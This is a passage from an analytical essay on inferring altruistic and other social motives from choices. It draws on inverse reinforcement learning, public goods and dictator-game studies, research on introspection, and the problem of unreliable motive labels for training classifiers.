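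Villin and Dimitrakakis consider these one at a time but only state that no combination works either, which leaves a small gap. The result also has an exception if A's partners are indifferent to everything that happens, because their rewards are then the same in every state and any λ fits A's behaviour. Neither point undermines the central idea, illustrated by the table with B and C, that changing an agent's partner changes how much an act benefits the partner but not how much the agent likes the act.

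### Tests on simulated agents

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two of their own methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Three of four simulated agents played at a time, which allowed four possible groups. The simulation gave each agent a λ between −5 and 5 and a reward of 1 for some randomly chosen combinations of state and action. The methods received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split among all four groups.

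Their main method works in two stages. It first estimates the ways of playing that could have produced the records, and then looks for rewards and values of λ under which such play would be nearly what the noisy-choice formula predicts. Their other method, which they call the direct one, skips the first stage. For each candidate set of rewards, it calculates how the agents should play and how likely the records would then be. The table gives the error in the estimated λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

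| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Older method based on inverse Q-learning | not tested | 0.855 |
| Older adversarial method | not tested | 3.313 |

For the main method, observing several groups instead of one cut the error to about a fifteenth with the same amount of data. The direct method, however, did well with a single group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what behaviour alone can establish, because the program also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an action carries no special reward until the data suggest one. Those assumptions suited the simulated agents and probably supplied much of the information that behaviour alone could not. When Villin and Dimitrakakis had the program assume almost nothing about rewards at the start, its estimates of the agents' own rewards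 became no better than guesses. The direct method was also less reliable in four-player games, where its errors grew as it received more data.

The scores are squared errors, so the best ones make the errors look smaller than they are. If "random guessing" means picking any number from −5 to 5 with equal probability, a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, and 0.352 to one of about 2.4. An error of 0.6 is small on a scale that runs from spite to self-sacrifice, but it is too large to distinguish a donor with λ = 0.5 from one who cares only about her own money.

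In a second test, three simulated chefs worked two at a time in a small kitchen. One got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All three were either selfish or slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and they could block each other's way to the pot. After inferring the rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an artificial partner that acted on the inferred rewards. They could set the partner's λ to any value, so they could make it generous even though none of the recorded chefs were.

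With records from all three pairs, the main method produced partners that helped about as much as a partner who knew the true rewards. The older Q-learning method, which could use records from only one pair, produced less helpful partners. When the researchers raised its λ, the chef working beside the partner did no better and sometimes did worse. This can happen when a model hasn't separated a chef's tastes from his hostility. If he stands at the pot to annoy a colleague and the model infers that he likes standing there, a "kind" partner will leave him the spot instead of cooking.

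The kitchen results again show that a program can copy someone's actions more closely but capture what matters to people less well. Villin and Dimitrakakis included a program that only copied the recorded play. When the main method had just one pair to learn from, the copying program's moves were closer to the ideal partner's, with an error of 0.188 against the main method's 0.340. But the chefs' results were further from what an ideal partner would have given them, with an error of 0.548 against 0.330.

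### What the theorem takes for granted

All of these agents were simulated, and they followed the formula the methods rely on. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Villin and Dimitrakakis relax it by allowing agents to be only nearly optimal, but they acknowledge that their measure of near-optimality may not capture human irrationality. Four further assumptions would cause problems when applying the methods to people.

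Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, but a donor often knows little about the stranger she helps. Suppose A thinks B will gain 4 points if she shares, but B gains only 1. If A loses 1 point by sharing and still prefers sharing to not sharing by 1 point, her λ is 0.5. An observer who uses B's true gain will calculate a λ of 2 and mistake A's error about B for extraordinary generosity. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) covers the case where agents cooperate without observing others' rewards.

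Each agent also has the same λ towards everyone, whereas people care more about some than others. In the eviction study by Cialdini and colleagues, students offered far more help to family members than to near strangers. If A shares with her brother and not with C, she may care less about C, but a model with a single λ cannot represent that. Giving her a separate λ for each partner would be more realistic, but each new partner would add another unknown, and the proof depends on λ staying the same when the partner changes.

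The third assumption is that everyone's choices are equally noisy. This puts their rewards in a common unit, which is necessary because λ compares one person's reward with another's. Suppose B gains 4 points but chooses half as consistently as A does. An observer who assumes they are equally consistent will infer that B gains only 2 points, and will need a λ of 1 instead of 0.5 to explain why A shares. A would therefore look kinder if B were tired or distracted. Experiments with money partly avoid this problem by measuring rewards in dollars, though a dollar may not mean the same to both people.

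Finally, a person's own reward must stay the same from group to group. A woman who enjoys sharing only with people she finds charming violates this condition, even if she doesn't care about their welfare.

Randomly assigning partners, as laboratories often do, would prevent people from choosing whom they help, but they could still care more about some partners than others.

### Drivers who let others in

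Researchers who estimate social weights from human behaviour have mostly tried to infer less from their data. In an early example, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues (2019) wanted autonomous cars to predict whether a human driver would let them merge. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between self and other as an angle. The driver's total reward is her own reward times the cosine of the angle, plus the other driver's reward times the sine. An angle of 0 degrees means that she considers only herself, and 45 degrees means that she weighs both equally. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to about 27 degrees.

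Their program estimated each driver's angle from her driving and used it to predict where she would go next. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, including the angle reduced prediction errors by 25 percent in a test on 92 merges by human drivers. The program also rated merging drivers as more competitive than drivers already on the road.

The reduction in error shows that the angle captures something real about how people drive, although 92 merges is a small sample. It doesn't show that the angle measures concern for others. A driver who leaves a gap may want to help, but she may also fear a collision, want to avoid being honked at, or be in no hurry. If the formula for her own reward leaves out any of these other reasons, their effect will be included in the estimated angle, and the model will overestimate how much she cares about others.

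The result for merging drivers raises the same doubt. Most people who merge on one trip drive on the main road on another, so merging drivers are unlikely to be more selfish people. More likely, a driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting. In that case, the angle partly measures the situation, contrary to the assumption that λ is a trait of the person.

Later work on driving has not needed to resolve this. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at the Intersection*, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how human drivers evaluate their options at crossings. They sorted the intentions of surrounding vehicles into "defensive" and "cooperative", which describe ways of driving. *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* describes how Sadigh and colleagues had a program learn a human driver's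 reward function so that the car could influence her actions. If the car can make her brake by edging forward, it doesn't matter for that purpose whether she brakes out of courtesy or alarm.

### People who switch between giving and keeping

Public goods games offer cleaner records because the payoffs are known. In each round, every player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Suppose there are four players and each gets back 0.4 units for every unit contributed. A player who contributes one unit loses 0.6 overall, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

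The λ she needs to contribute depends on how λ is defined. If it multiplies the others' total gain, she contributes when λ is above 0.5. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula, it multiplies their average gain of 0.4, so she contributes when λ is above 1.5. The same choice by the same person can therefore give a λ three times as large in one study as in another.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) draws on 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in experiments lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. After each round, players saw the average contribution of the others in their group. Earlier studies had sorted players into types such as free riders, who contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators, who match what others give, but had typically labelled between a fifth and a third of players "confused"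 or "other".

Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, using a technique that matches similar curves even if one runs a few rounds behind the other. A player who stops contributing in round 3 then resembles one who stops in round 7. In the 10-round games, this produced six groups. For each group, they then used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that allows a person to switch between reward functions, which they called intentions, from round to round. Going from one intention to two improved the fit the most, and they named the two "cooperative" and "defecting".

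The familiar groups were people who never gave, people who gave throughout, and people who gave until some point and then stopped. Another group, which Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, moved back and forth between the two intentions, with a nearly even chance of changing each round. Across all the games, 628 players, or 21.4 percent, were Switchers. They made up 41 percent of players in the 7-round games, 34 percent in the 10-round games, 10 percent in the 20-round games and none in the 30-round games.

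Hausladen and colleagues suggest that Switchers are exploring, and that they settle on a strategy when the game gives them time. The decline with game length fits that idea, but the data come from separate experiments, so the shorter and longer games may have differed in other ways. "Intention" is also too strong a word here. If a person has an even chance of changing her intention each round, her current intention doesn't help predict her next one. The estimated chance for Switchers was close to even, at 39 to 48 percent, and they responded only weakly to what others gave. Someone who did not understand the game might well behave the same way.

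Hausladen and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how much of what people contribute in these games comes from caring about others and how much from misunderstanding the rules. A player who mistakenly believes that contributing will make her richer looks like an altruist to an observer who assumes she understands the payoffs. One remedy is to have people play some rounds with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. The computer then plays the role of C in the earlier example.

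The assignment of individual players to groups is also uncertain. When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the sorting on random subsets of the players, the overall division was similar each time. Yet they report that individuals returned to their usual group in only 29.9 percent of the repetitions, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the numbering of the groups changed between runs. In any case, about 27 percent of players were closer to a different group than to their own, so a label such as "Switcher" describes a pattern in the data better than it describes any one person.

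The larger limitation for identifying motives is that the reward functions in Hausladen and colleagues' model have no separate term for how much the others *earn*, so the model cannot yield a λ. It describes a state by what the others contributed and an action by what the player contributed. A "cooperative" intention is a reward function that assigns high rewards to large contributions, so saying that a player had a cooperative intention is close to saying that she was inclined to contribute.

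In one of Hausladen and colleagues' groups, players gave generously at first and cut their contributions towards the end of the game. The researchers connect this pattern with an interpretation from earlier research, in which far-sighted free riders "feed the cow" in the early rounds to milk it later. Such a player would appear to have a cooperative intention in round 2, when she is already planning to exploit the others in round 9. Another player with the same record might have started out wanting to help the group and given up when the others did not follow. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that similar contribution paths may come from different motives.

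They draw a practical lesson that holds despite this problem. Switchers often go back to contributing after a round or two, so partners who wait before retaliating may save a relationship that would otherwise collapse. That advice depends on what people will do next, so anyone can follow it without knowing why.

### A weight on welfare is not a feeling

Suppose that all the assumptions held for people, and that an observer who saw a woman in several groups found her λ to be exactly 0.5. The observer would then know that the woman responds to what her partners gain, and doesn't just like sharing for its own sake. Changing her partners distinguishes these two motives, much as the tax distinguished an altruist from a warm-glow giver.

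We still don't know her reason for sharing, just as we didn't know the reasons of the donors who switched at 2 dollars. A woman could have a λ of 0.5 because she feels for her partner, acts on principle, wants to impress her employer or wants only the pleasure she gets from her partners' success. In all four cases, she would share with B and mostly stop sharing with C.

Villin and Dimitrakakis do not claim otherwise. They define altruism as "any behavior that increases another person's welfare" and cite a book by Batson in support, although Batson's definition depends on the person's ultimate goal. All four women are altruists by their definition, but the employee and the pleasure seeker are egoists by Batson's.

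An observer could make progress by estimating λ separately under different conditions. If the employee's λ falls to 0 when her employer cannot find out what she did, concern for her reputation explained it. If people's λ is higher when they have just imagined how the other person feels than when they have tried to stay objective, feeling accounts for at least the difference. Both comparisons require records of the condition under which each person acted. Both also treat λ as something to explain, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as a fixed trait.

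A low λ doesn't prove that someone lacks empathy, either. The formula counts other people's rewards, which the observer infers from what they try to get, but what people try to get isn't always good for them. A father might refuse his daughter a third ice cream because he cares about her. An observer who saw only their behaviour might give him a negative λ, which indicates an antagonist, because he stopped her from getting something she clearly wanted.

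## What can serve as the correct answer when a model is trained to name motives?

Villin and Dimitrakakis could measure the error in each estimated λ because they had built the agents and chosen the true values. Nobody can choose the true values for a person, but a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) cannot learn to name motives until someone has labelled each gift in its training data "empathic" or "self-interested". This motive label can come from the giver, an onlooker, the treatment an experimenter gave the giver, or a model fitted to the giver's choices.

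### Asking the giver

People readily explain why they did something, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that having an answer doesn't show that people know the real reason. In their best-known study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when interviewers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, so they are right only when the real cause is plausible.

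Their review includes a case about helping, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that a person is less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The researchers asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always said no.

This evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking silly, and people have a strong reason to deny that something as trivial as a few bystanders kept them from helping. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A man who doesn't realise that the bystanders kept him from helping may still know that he wanted the victim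 to recover. But a donor who says she gave for her neighbour's sake is claiming that her wish to help the neighbour moved her to give, and that claim can be false even if she had the wish.

Self-reports have proved more accurate in later experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards people reported how much each feature had influenced their choices. The correlation between these reports and the weights the researchers inferred from the choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes had relied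 on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the people who had made them.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) tests how well people report their motives for choices that affect others, in experiments with 2,191 people. Participants' reports of how much they wanted various outcomes matched their choices well, were more accurate than observers' guesses, and changed correctly when the experimenters shifted their preferences. However, people who fell short of their own standards tended to distort their reports of how much they wanted to benefit others. Memory seems to make this worse. In Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues' *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people recalled being more generous than they had been, even when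 they could earn money by remembering accurately. This happened mainly among those who had violated their own standards. Researchers who want givers to label their own motives should therefore ask soon after the gift, and should expect the worst errors from people who were less generous than they think they should have been.

Both studies concern how much a person wants an outcome, which is closer to λ than to an ultimate goal. A woman may correctly report that she wanted the stranger to have 5 dollars without knowing whether she wanted it for his sake. Her report of why she wanted it is also more open to the bias towards good-sounding answers that Weiß and colleagues warn about, because no single choice can show that it is wrong.

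Some donors know themselves better than others do. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) show that limited self-knowledge can bias survey conclusions, and they estimate how precise each respondent is from the pattern of her answers. Giving more weight to precise respondents would reduce the influence of vague labels, but a donor who consistently flatters herself might still look precise.

### Asking an onlooker

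An onlooker does not need to defend the giver's self-image, but her judgement can depend on things unrelated to the giver's motive. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, had people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality 4.75 out of 9 on average, while those who read that she worked at a coffee shop rated it 5.62, although both stories described his intentions as self-interested. People who read both stories rated him about equally moral in each.

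In another of their experiments, a business owner who wanted more customers either donated millions to charity or spent the money on advertising. Readers rated him 5.70 for donating and 6.34 for advertising. When the researchers reminded readers what else he could have done with the money, the ratings reversed, to 6.53 for donating and 5.49 for advertising. Newman and Cain argue that a self-interested donation makes people think of a purer one, whereas advertising doesn't make them think of charity.

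These are ratings of morality, so they don't show that observers misread motives. But they show that if someone labelling gifts answers "Was this altruistic?" by judging the giver's morality, a donor who gets a tax deduction might receive a harsher label than the facts support. The label could also depend on which story the labeller had read just before.

Givers and onlookers may differ most over public gifts. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) consider whether people expect others to judge their public good deeds more kindly than they judge other people's. If they do, a model trained on givers' labels would associate an audience with better motives than a model trained on onlookers' labels of the same gifts would. In *How inferred motives shape moral judgements*, Carlson, Bigman and colleagues discuss how mixed motives complicate the observer's task. A labeller with only two options has to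 put a 60–40 mixture of motives under one of them. Language models that label written descriptions also do so from an onlooker's position, and they may have learned these habits from the human writing they were trained on.

### Using the treatment as the label

In an experiment, the researcher can use each participant's assigned condition as the label. For example, she records "empathy" for everyone told to imagine how Carol felt after her car accident, and "no empathy" for everyone told to stay objective. Hein and colleagues used labels of this kind in a brain study that compared empathy with reciprocity. If the researcher assigns the instructions at random, the giver's vanity and the onlooker's preferences can't affect the label. But the label shows only which condition a person was in, which may not be what moved that person to act.

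A helper's group label can differ from their motive in many cases. When escape was easy in Toi and Batson's experiment, 71 percent of the "empathy" group offered help, against 33 percent of the "no empathy" group. If the instruction to imagine deterred nobody from helping, then about 33 of every 71 helpers in the "empathy" group would also have helped under the other instruction, and they may have had any motive. The other 38, a little over half, helped because of the treatment, but nobody can tell which helpers they were. Some of the helpers labelled "no empathy" probably felt concern despite their instructions.

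A classifier trained on these labels might also learn to detect which instruction people were given. Imagining someone's feelings takes time, so if the features include response times, the model could separate the groups well without learning anything about why people helped.

Researchers often check whether a treatment worked by asking participants what they felt, which brings back the problems of self-report. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which a treatment had changed people's behaviour or bodily reactions, and most found no reliable difference in what people reported. In the five experiments for which they could obtain the figures, people's reports about their motives were unrelated to their behaviour. In one experiment, participants took a fake pill that they believed would cause trembling and palpitations. They then accepted four times as much electric current as others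 did, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 interviewed recalled making that connection. Even if that explanation is wrong, the pill made a difference that people could not report. A researcher who drops everyone who fails the check may therefore be dropping people on whom the treatment worked.

### Reading the label off a fitted model

A researcher can also fit several formulas to a person's choices, such as one for altruism and one for warm glow, and use the best fit as the label. This is circular, because the label depends on which formulas she wrote. If she wrote only those two, a reputation seeker will be labelled as one or the other. A classifier that matches 95 percent of these labels has learned to reproduce her fitting procedure, including its mistakes. If its inputs are the same choices she fitted the formulas to, it has only learned a shortcut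 for a calculation she had already done.

If researchers use the wrong formula to check people's reports of how they choose, they can mark accurate reports as wrong. This probably happened to some reports in self-knowledge studies from the 1970s and 1980s, which, according to Morris and colleagues, assumed that everyone weighs all the features of an option and adds them up. In Morris and colleagues' data, only 40 percent of people chose that way, and the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on a single feature.

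Morris and colleagues tested their fitting procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered those weights. This shows that the procedure works for anyone who chooses as the formulas assume, with the same weights for all 100 choices. They argue that any mismatch with real people adds noise, so people's reports must be at least as accurate as the figures suggest. This argument is reasonable as long as the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in people's reports.

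The study of prosocial motives also uses choices as its standard. A researcher who trusts self-reports and a choice model because they match each other has checked neither against the motive itself.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

Suppose that 60 of every 100 gifts are motivated by empathy and that their givers all say so. The other 40 are self-interested, but 70 percent of those givers also claim empathy.

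| True motive | Giver claims empathy | Giver admits self-interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Self-interested | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

A model that reproduces these labels perfectly identifies the true motive in 60 + 12 = 72 of the 100 cases. Of the 88 gifts it labels empathic, only 60 (68 percent) are. A model that always identified the true motive would match only 72 of the 100 labels, so a researcher who compared the two models on new gifts labelled in the same way would choose the first, less accurate one. She would even prefer a rule that labels every gift empathic to the model that is always correct, because the rule matches 88 labels, although it is right about only 60 gifts.

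Collecting data on more gifts of this kind doesn't help. In a sample of 100, the share of givers who claim empathy might be 85 or 91 percent by chance, and in a sample of a million it will be very close to 88. But she would also see 88 percent if 76 percent of gifts were empathic and half of the other givers claimed empathy, or if 40 percent were empathic and 80 percent of the others claimed it. If she knew the rate of false claims was 70 percent, she could solve p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.88 and find that the true share, p, is 0.6. But to learn that rate, she needs some givers whose motives she already knows.

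The errors can also reverse what the model learns about circumstances. Suppose half of the 100 gifts took place in front of an audience, and false claims are more common there:

| | Watched gifts | Private gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly empathic | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Self-interested, but giver claims empathy | 25 | 3 |
| Labelled empathic | 45 of 50 (90%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |

Private gifts are actually twice as likely to be motivated by empathy as gifts given while others watch, but a model trained on the labels would learn that the watched gifts are slightly more likely to be.

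### Checking labels when nobody knows the truth

One check is whether different sources of labels agree, but agreement is good evidence only if the sources don't make the same mistakes, and givers and onlookers often do. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students read an extract from a novel either with or without a description of a messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86 percent said it had increased the emotional impact, but the other students were just as moved, so it had no detectable effect. When the other students were shown the description, they predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group had reported. Both groups were wrong, probably because they shared the same idea of what moves a reader. Similarly, people who only heard about the bystander experiments thought, as the participants did, that bystanders would have no influence.

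With enough independent sources, a researcher can estimate how often each one is wrong. Say each source labels every gift either empathic or self-interested, and the sources' errors are independent among gifts with the same true motive. Two sources can produce four combinations of labels. The shares of these combinations must add up to 1, so they give her only three independent numbers. She needs five: the true share of empathic gifts and two error rates for each source. With three sources, she has seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is generally enough if each source does better than guessing. But the calculation recovers only what the sources have in common. If a giver's report, an onlooker's judgement and a fitted model all depend mainly on the size of the gift, she will have measured generosity rather than empathy.

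Economists commonly check questionnaires against choices people make with real money. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that this check may fail to produce reliable measures. A questionnaire about motives could match people's gifts in one setting because everyone there had the same audience, and fail to match them in another.

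The other check is whether the labels predict what people do when circumstances change. Suppose now that all 100 gifts took place in public, and that the 40 self-interested givers wanted only a good reputation. If the labels are right, 88 people would give again with nobody watching. If only 60 do, the researcher knows that something is wrong with the labels and which 28 people to look at. Privacy would not affect givers who want a warm glow, so to test their labels she would have to change what the recipient already has.

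Correct predictions alone don't show that a motive label is right, since the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' simulations recovered almost none of the reward. A model given the label should therefore predict better than one given only the same records. The researcher also has to write down her predictions before seeing the results, because afterwards she could find a motive to fit almost any of them.

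Even then, some people may stop giving in private because they feel they have done their share. To find out how many, she should make the same second request in public to a randomly chosen part of the group.

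## How well do models fitted to people's choices name motives?

A model that only has to predict what someone will do next can be trained on choices alone, without motive labels. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Unflinchingly Selfish*, Epstein, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 1,067 people each make 20 choices in dictator games, and compared three methods of predicting those choices. They scored each method by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the share of all pairs of one generous and one selfish choice in which the method gave the generous choice the higher score. For example, if a method scores two generous choices 0.8 and 0.6, and two selfish ones 0.7 and 0.3, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

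A single model for everyone reached 0.69, models for three behavioural types reached 0.88, and separate models for each person reached 0.89. Knowing a person's type therefore helps almost as much as knowing the individual. But a type only summarises how people choose, for example that they give when it costs them less than 3 dollars, and doesn't explain why they choose that way.

### Three types, and a test on new situations

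Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, also found three types. Their 1,731 participants were broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, and the data came from 2017 and 2020. People divided real money with an anonymous person, and could pay to reduce the other's money as well as to increase it. The option to reduce it helps distinguish people who like equal shares from people who like others to have more. Both will give to a poorer person, but only those who like equal shares might pay to take money away from a richer one.

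Fehr and colleagues sorted people by their raw choices, without assuming any formula. They set how far a person's choices could lie from the centre of her group, and an algorithm worked out how many groups that required. In each of the four data sets, the largest group (45 to 53 percent), which they call inequality averse, mostly made payoffs more equal. The group they call altruistic (30 to 42 percent) paid to help people who were worse off but refused to pay to reduce anyone's money. The group they call predominantly selfish (10 to 24 percent) mostly took whatever gave them the most. When they allowed only two groups, the algorithm merged the selfish people with the inequality-averse ones in one data set and with the altruists in another.

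They then fitted a formula with two weights to people's choices in some of the situations, and used it to predict what the same people chose in others. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

| Model | Exact choices predicted in new situations |
|---|---|
| Two weights for each person | 67.9–70.4% |
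| Two weights for each of the three types | 66.5–72.5% |
| Boosted trees | 27.9–33.0% |

The trees had predicted between 96.8 and 99.9 percent of choices in the situations used for training, but little of what they learned there carried over to new ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of machine learning, because a decision tree treats all values beyond its last split alike and so handles unfamiliar amounts poorly. Even so, a researcher who had looked only at the training situations would have picked the trees as the better account of what people want.

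The formula with two weights carries over, so it probably captures at least part of how people trade their own money against someone else's. But fitting it still only estimates weights, like the λ that inverse reinforcement learning looks for. A person falls into the altruistic group if she pays to help those who are worse off, whether she feels for them, follows a principle or enjoys giving.

### Centaur

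Training on more data does not remove the difficulty. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on written records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

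Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its answers in anything like the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always give one particular answer. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions.

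Patterns in earlier choices are a legitimate basis for predicting later ones, and they are often enough. But the instructions participants received can be the most important evidence of their motives. In Toi and Batson's experiment, for example, only the instructions differed between the high- and low-empathy groups. A model whose predictions barely depend on the instructions could do well on average and still miss that difference.

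### Seven motives in one formula

In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the motives into their model from the start. They tested 157 students in a laboratory and 1,258 people online. Each participant saw how one player, the "transgressor", had divided 100 tokens with another, the "victim". The participant had 50 tokens and could accept or refuse an offer to intervene, such as spending 20 tokens to give the victim 60 or to take 60 from the transgressor.

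The researchers varied how unequal the division was, what the intervention cost, whether it moved 1.5 or 3 times that cost, and whether it helped or punished. Each participant faced all 100 resulting situations three times. Participants believed real people had made the divisions, although a program had generated them.

With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with λ, the model gives each option this value:

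value = own tokens
− a × (how far the others are ahead of her)
− b × (how far she is ahead of the others)
− c × (the transgressor's lead over the victim) × D
+ w × (the total held by the other two)
+ k × (the victim's lead over the transgressor)

D is a discount that depends on the cost of intervening. The weights a, b, c, w and k stand for five motives. Suppose the transgressor has kept 88 tokens and left the victim 12, and intervening costs 20 and moves 60:

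| | Do nothing | Help the victim | Punish the transgressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tokens | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| How far the others are ahead of her | 38 | 100 | 0 |
| How far she is ahead of the others | 38 | 0 | 20 |
| Transgressor's lead over victim | 76 | 16 | 16 |
| Total held by the other two | 100 | 160 | 40 |

A woman with c = 0.5 and no other concern would accept either offer, because each costs her 20 and reduces the transgressor's lead by 60, which is worth 30 to her. If she instead has w = 0.5 and no other concern, helping is again worth 30, but punishing destroys 60 tokens and makes things worse. If she only dislikes being behind, with a = 0.6, she gains about 23 by punishing, whereas helping would leave her behind both of the others. No single column separates all the motives, so the experiment needed many situations.

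The discount accounts for the remaining two motives:

D = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(η × cost ÷ 50))

D equals 1 when η is 0. When η is above 0, D shrinks as the cost of intervening rises. Each person has one η for the gap if she does nothing and another for the gap that remains if she intervenes. If the woman with c = 0.5 has an η of 2 for doing nothing and 0 for intervening, then at a cost of 20, D for doing nothing is about 0.62, and the transgressor's lead of 76 counts as only 47. Reducing the lead to 16 is now worth less than 16 tokens to her, so she keeps her 20. Wu and colleagues say that such people act *as if* they underestimated the inequality. They added these terms because people responded less to inequality when intervening was expensive, a pattern that fixed weights could not reproduce.

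### How the models competed, and what recovery proves

To test whether all seven motives were needed, Wu and colleagues compared seven models of increasing complexity. The first assumed that people intervene at a fixed rate, the second assumed that they care only about their own tokens, and each later model added another class of social motive. The team fitted each model separately to each person's 300 decisions. Because a model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, they scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which favours models that make the actual choices likely but penalises each extra number. The full model scored best in both experiments. In the laboratory, the estimated probability that it described the group better than the other six was above 99.99 percent.

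The researchers also checked whether the comparison was fair. They generated artificial choices from each model and fitted all seven models to them. The full model never fitted a simpler model's data best, so its flexibility alone did not explain why it had fitted people's choices best.

In a related check called parameter recovery, researchers simulate people with known weights and test whether the fitting procedure finds those weights again. Wu and colleagues concluded from such simulations that the procedure could tell the weights apart. Some weights, such as b and c, were correlated across the real participants. But when the researchers shuffled the weights among simulated people, the estimates showed little correlation, which suggests that the original correlation came from the participants rather than the procedure.

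If people choose by this formula, 300 well-chosen decisions are enough to find their weights, but this doesn't show that each weight corresponds to a motive. Suppose a participant's single wish is for the victim to have more, and she values each of the victim's tokens at half of one of her own. The formula has no term for the victim's tokens alone, but it describes her exactly when w, c and k all equal 0.25 and there is no discount. In the table, helping raises the total by 60, which is worth 15 to her, and reduces the transgressor's lead by 60, which is worth another 15. The sum is 30, half of the 60 tokens that the victim gains. When she punishes, the two terms cancel out, as they should, because the victim gains nothing.

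The match holds in all 100 situations, including those where helping puts the victim ahead. She has only one concern, but a researcher would recover her three weights correctly and report that she cares about the total, dislikes inequality and likes to see the victim overtake the transgressor.

She isn't typical of the people in the study. If most people were like her, those with a high value for one of the three weights would tend to have high values for the other two. Wu and colleagues report three strongly linked pairs, but none consists of two of these weights. People in the laboratory also punished in 18 percent of trials and helped in 25 percent, and punishment gives the victim nothing. But the participants might well include someone like her, and she is the person that someone looking for empathy would most want to find.

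### What the weights say about feeling

Wu and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire that measures empathic concern as a lasting trait. People who scored higher discounted inequality less when they did nothing. The link was real but weak. After the researchers allowed for the other discount, the correlation was −0.25 in the laboratory and −0.12 online, or about 6 percent and 1 percent of the differences between people. A general questionnaire may be a poor guide to what someone feels about a stranger's 12 tokens, so this doesn't prove that feeling played no part, but it does mean that the weights shouldn't be treated as a measure of feeling.

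The names of the behavioural types imply more about motive than the fitted weights show. In the laboratory, 35 percent of participants were "justice warriors", who intervened often when inequality was high and the cost fairly low. Another 18 percent were "pragmatic helpers", who preferred helping to punishing and responded little to cost or inequality. The other 47 percent rarely intervened unless it was cheap. Wu and colleagues call them "rational moralists" and say they seek an acceptable standard of morality at the lowest cost to themselves. But the formula includes no moral standard that a person could meet and then stop intervening. People who care slightly about others and dislike paying would behave in much the same way.

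Among online participants, 39 percent fitted none of these types, and a simple formula based directly on cost, inequality and the kind of offer described their choices better. Of this group, 229 appeared to choose at random, 191 responded only to the cost, and 72 always helped and never punished. Wu and colleagues attribute this to low effort, and the group did do worse on attention checks. Low effort fits the random choices, but the 72 who always helped and never punished may have been following a rule they took seriously.

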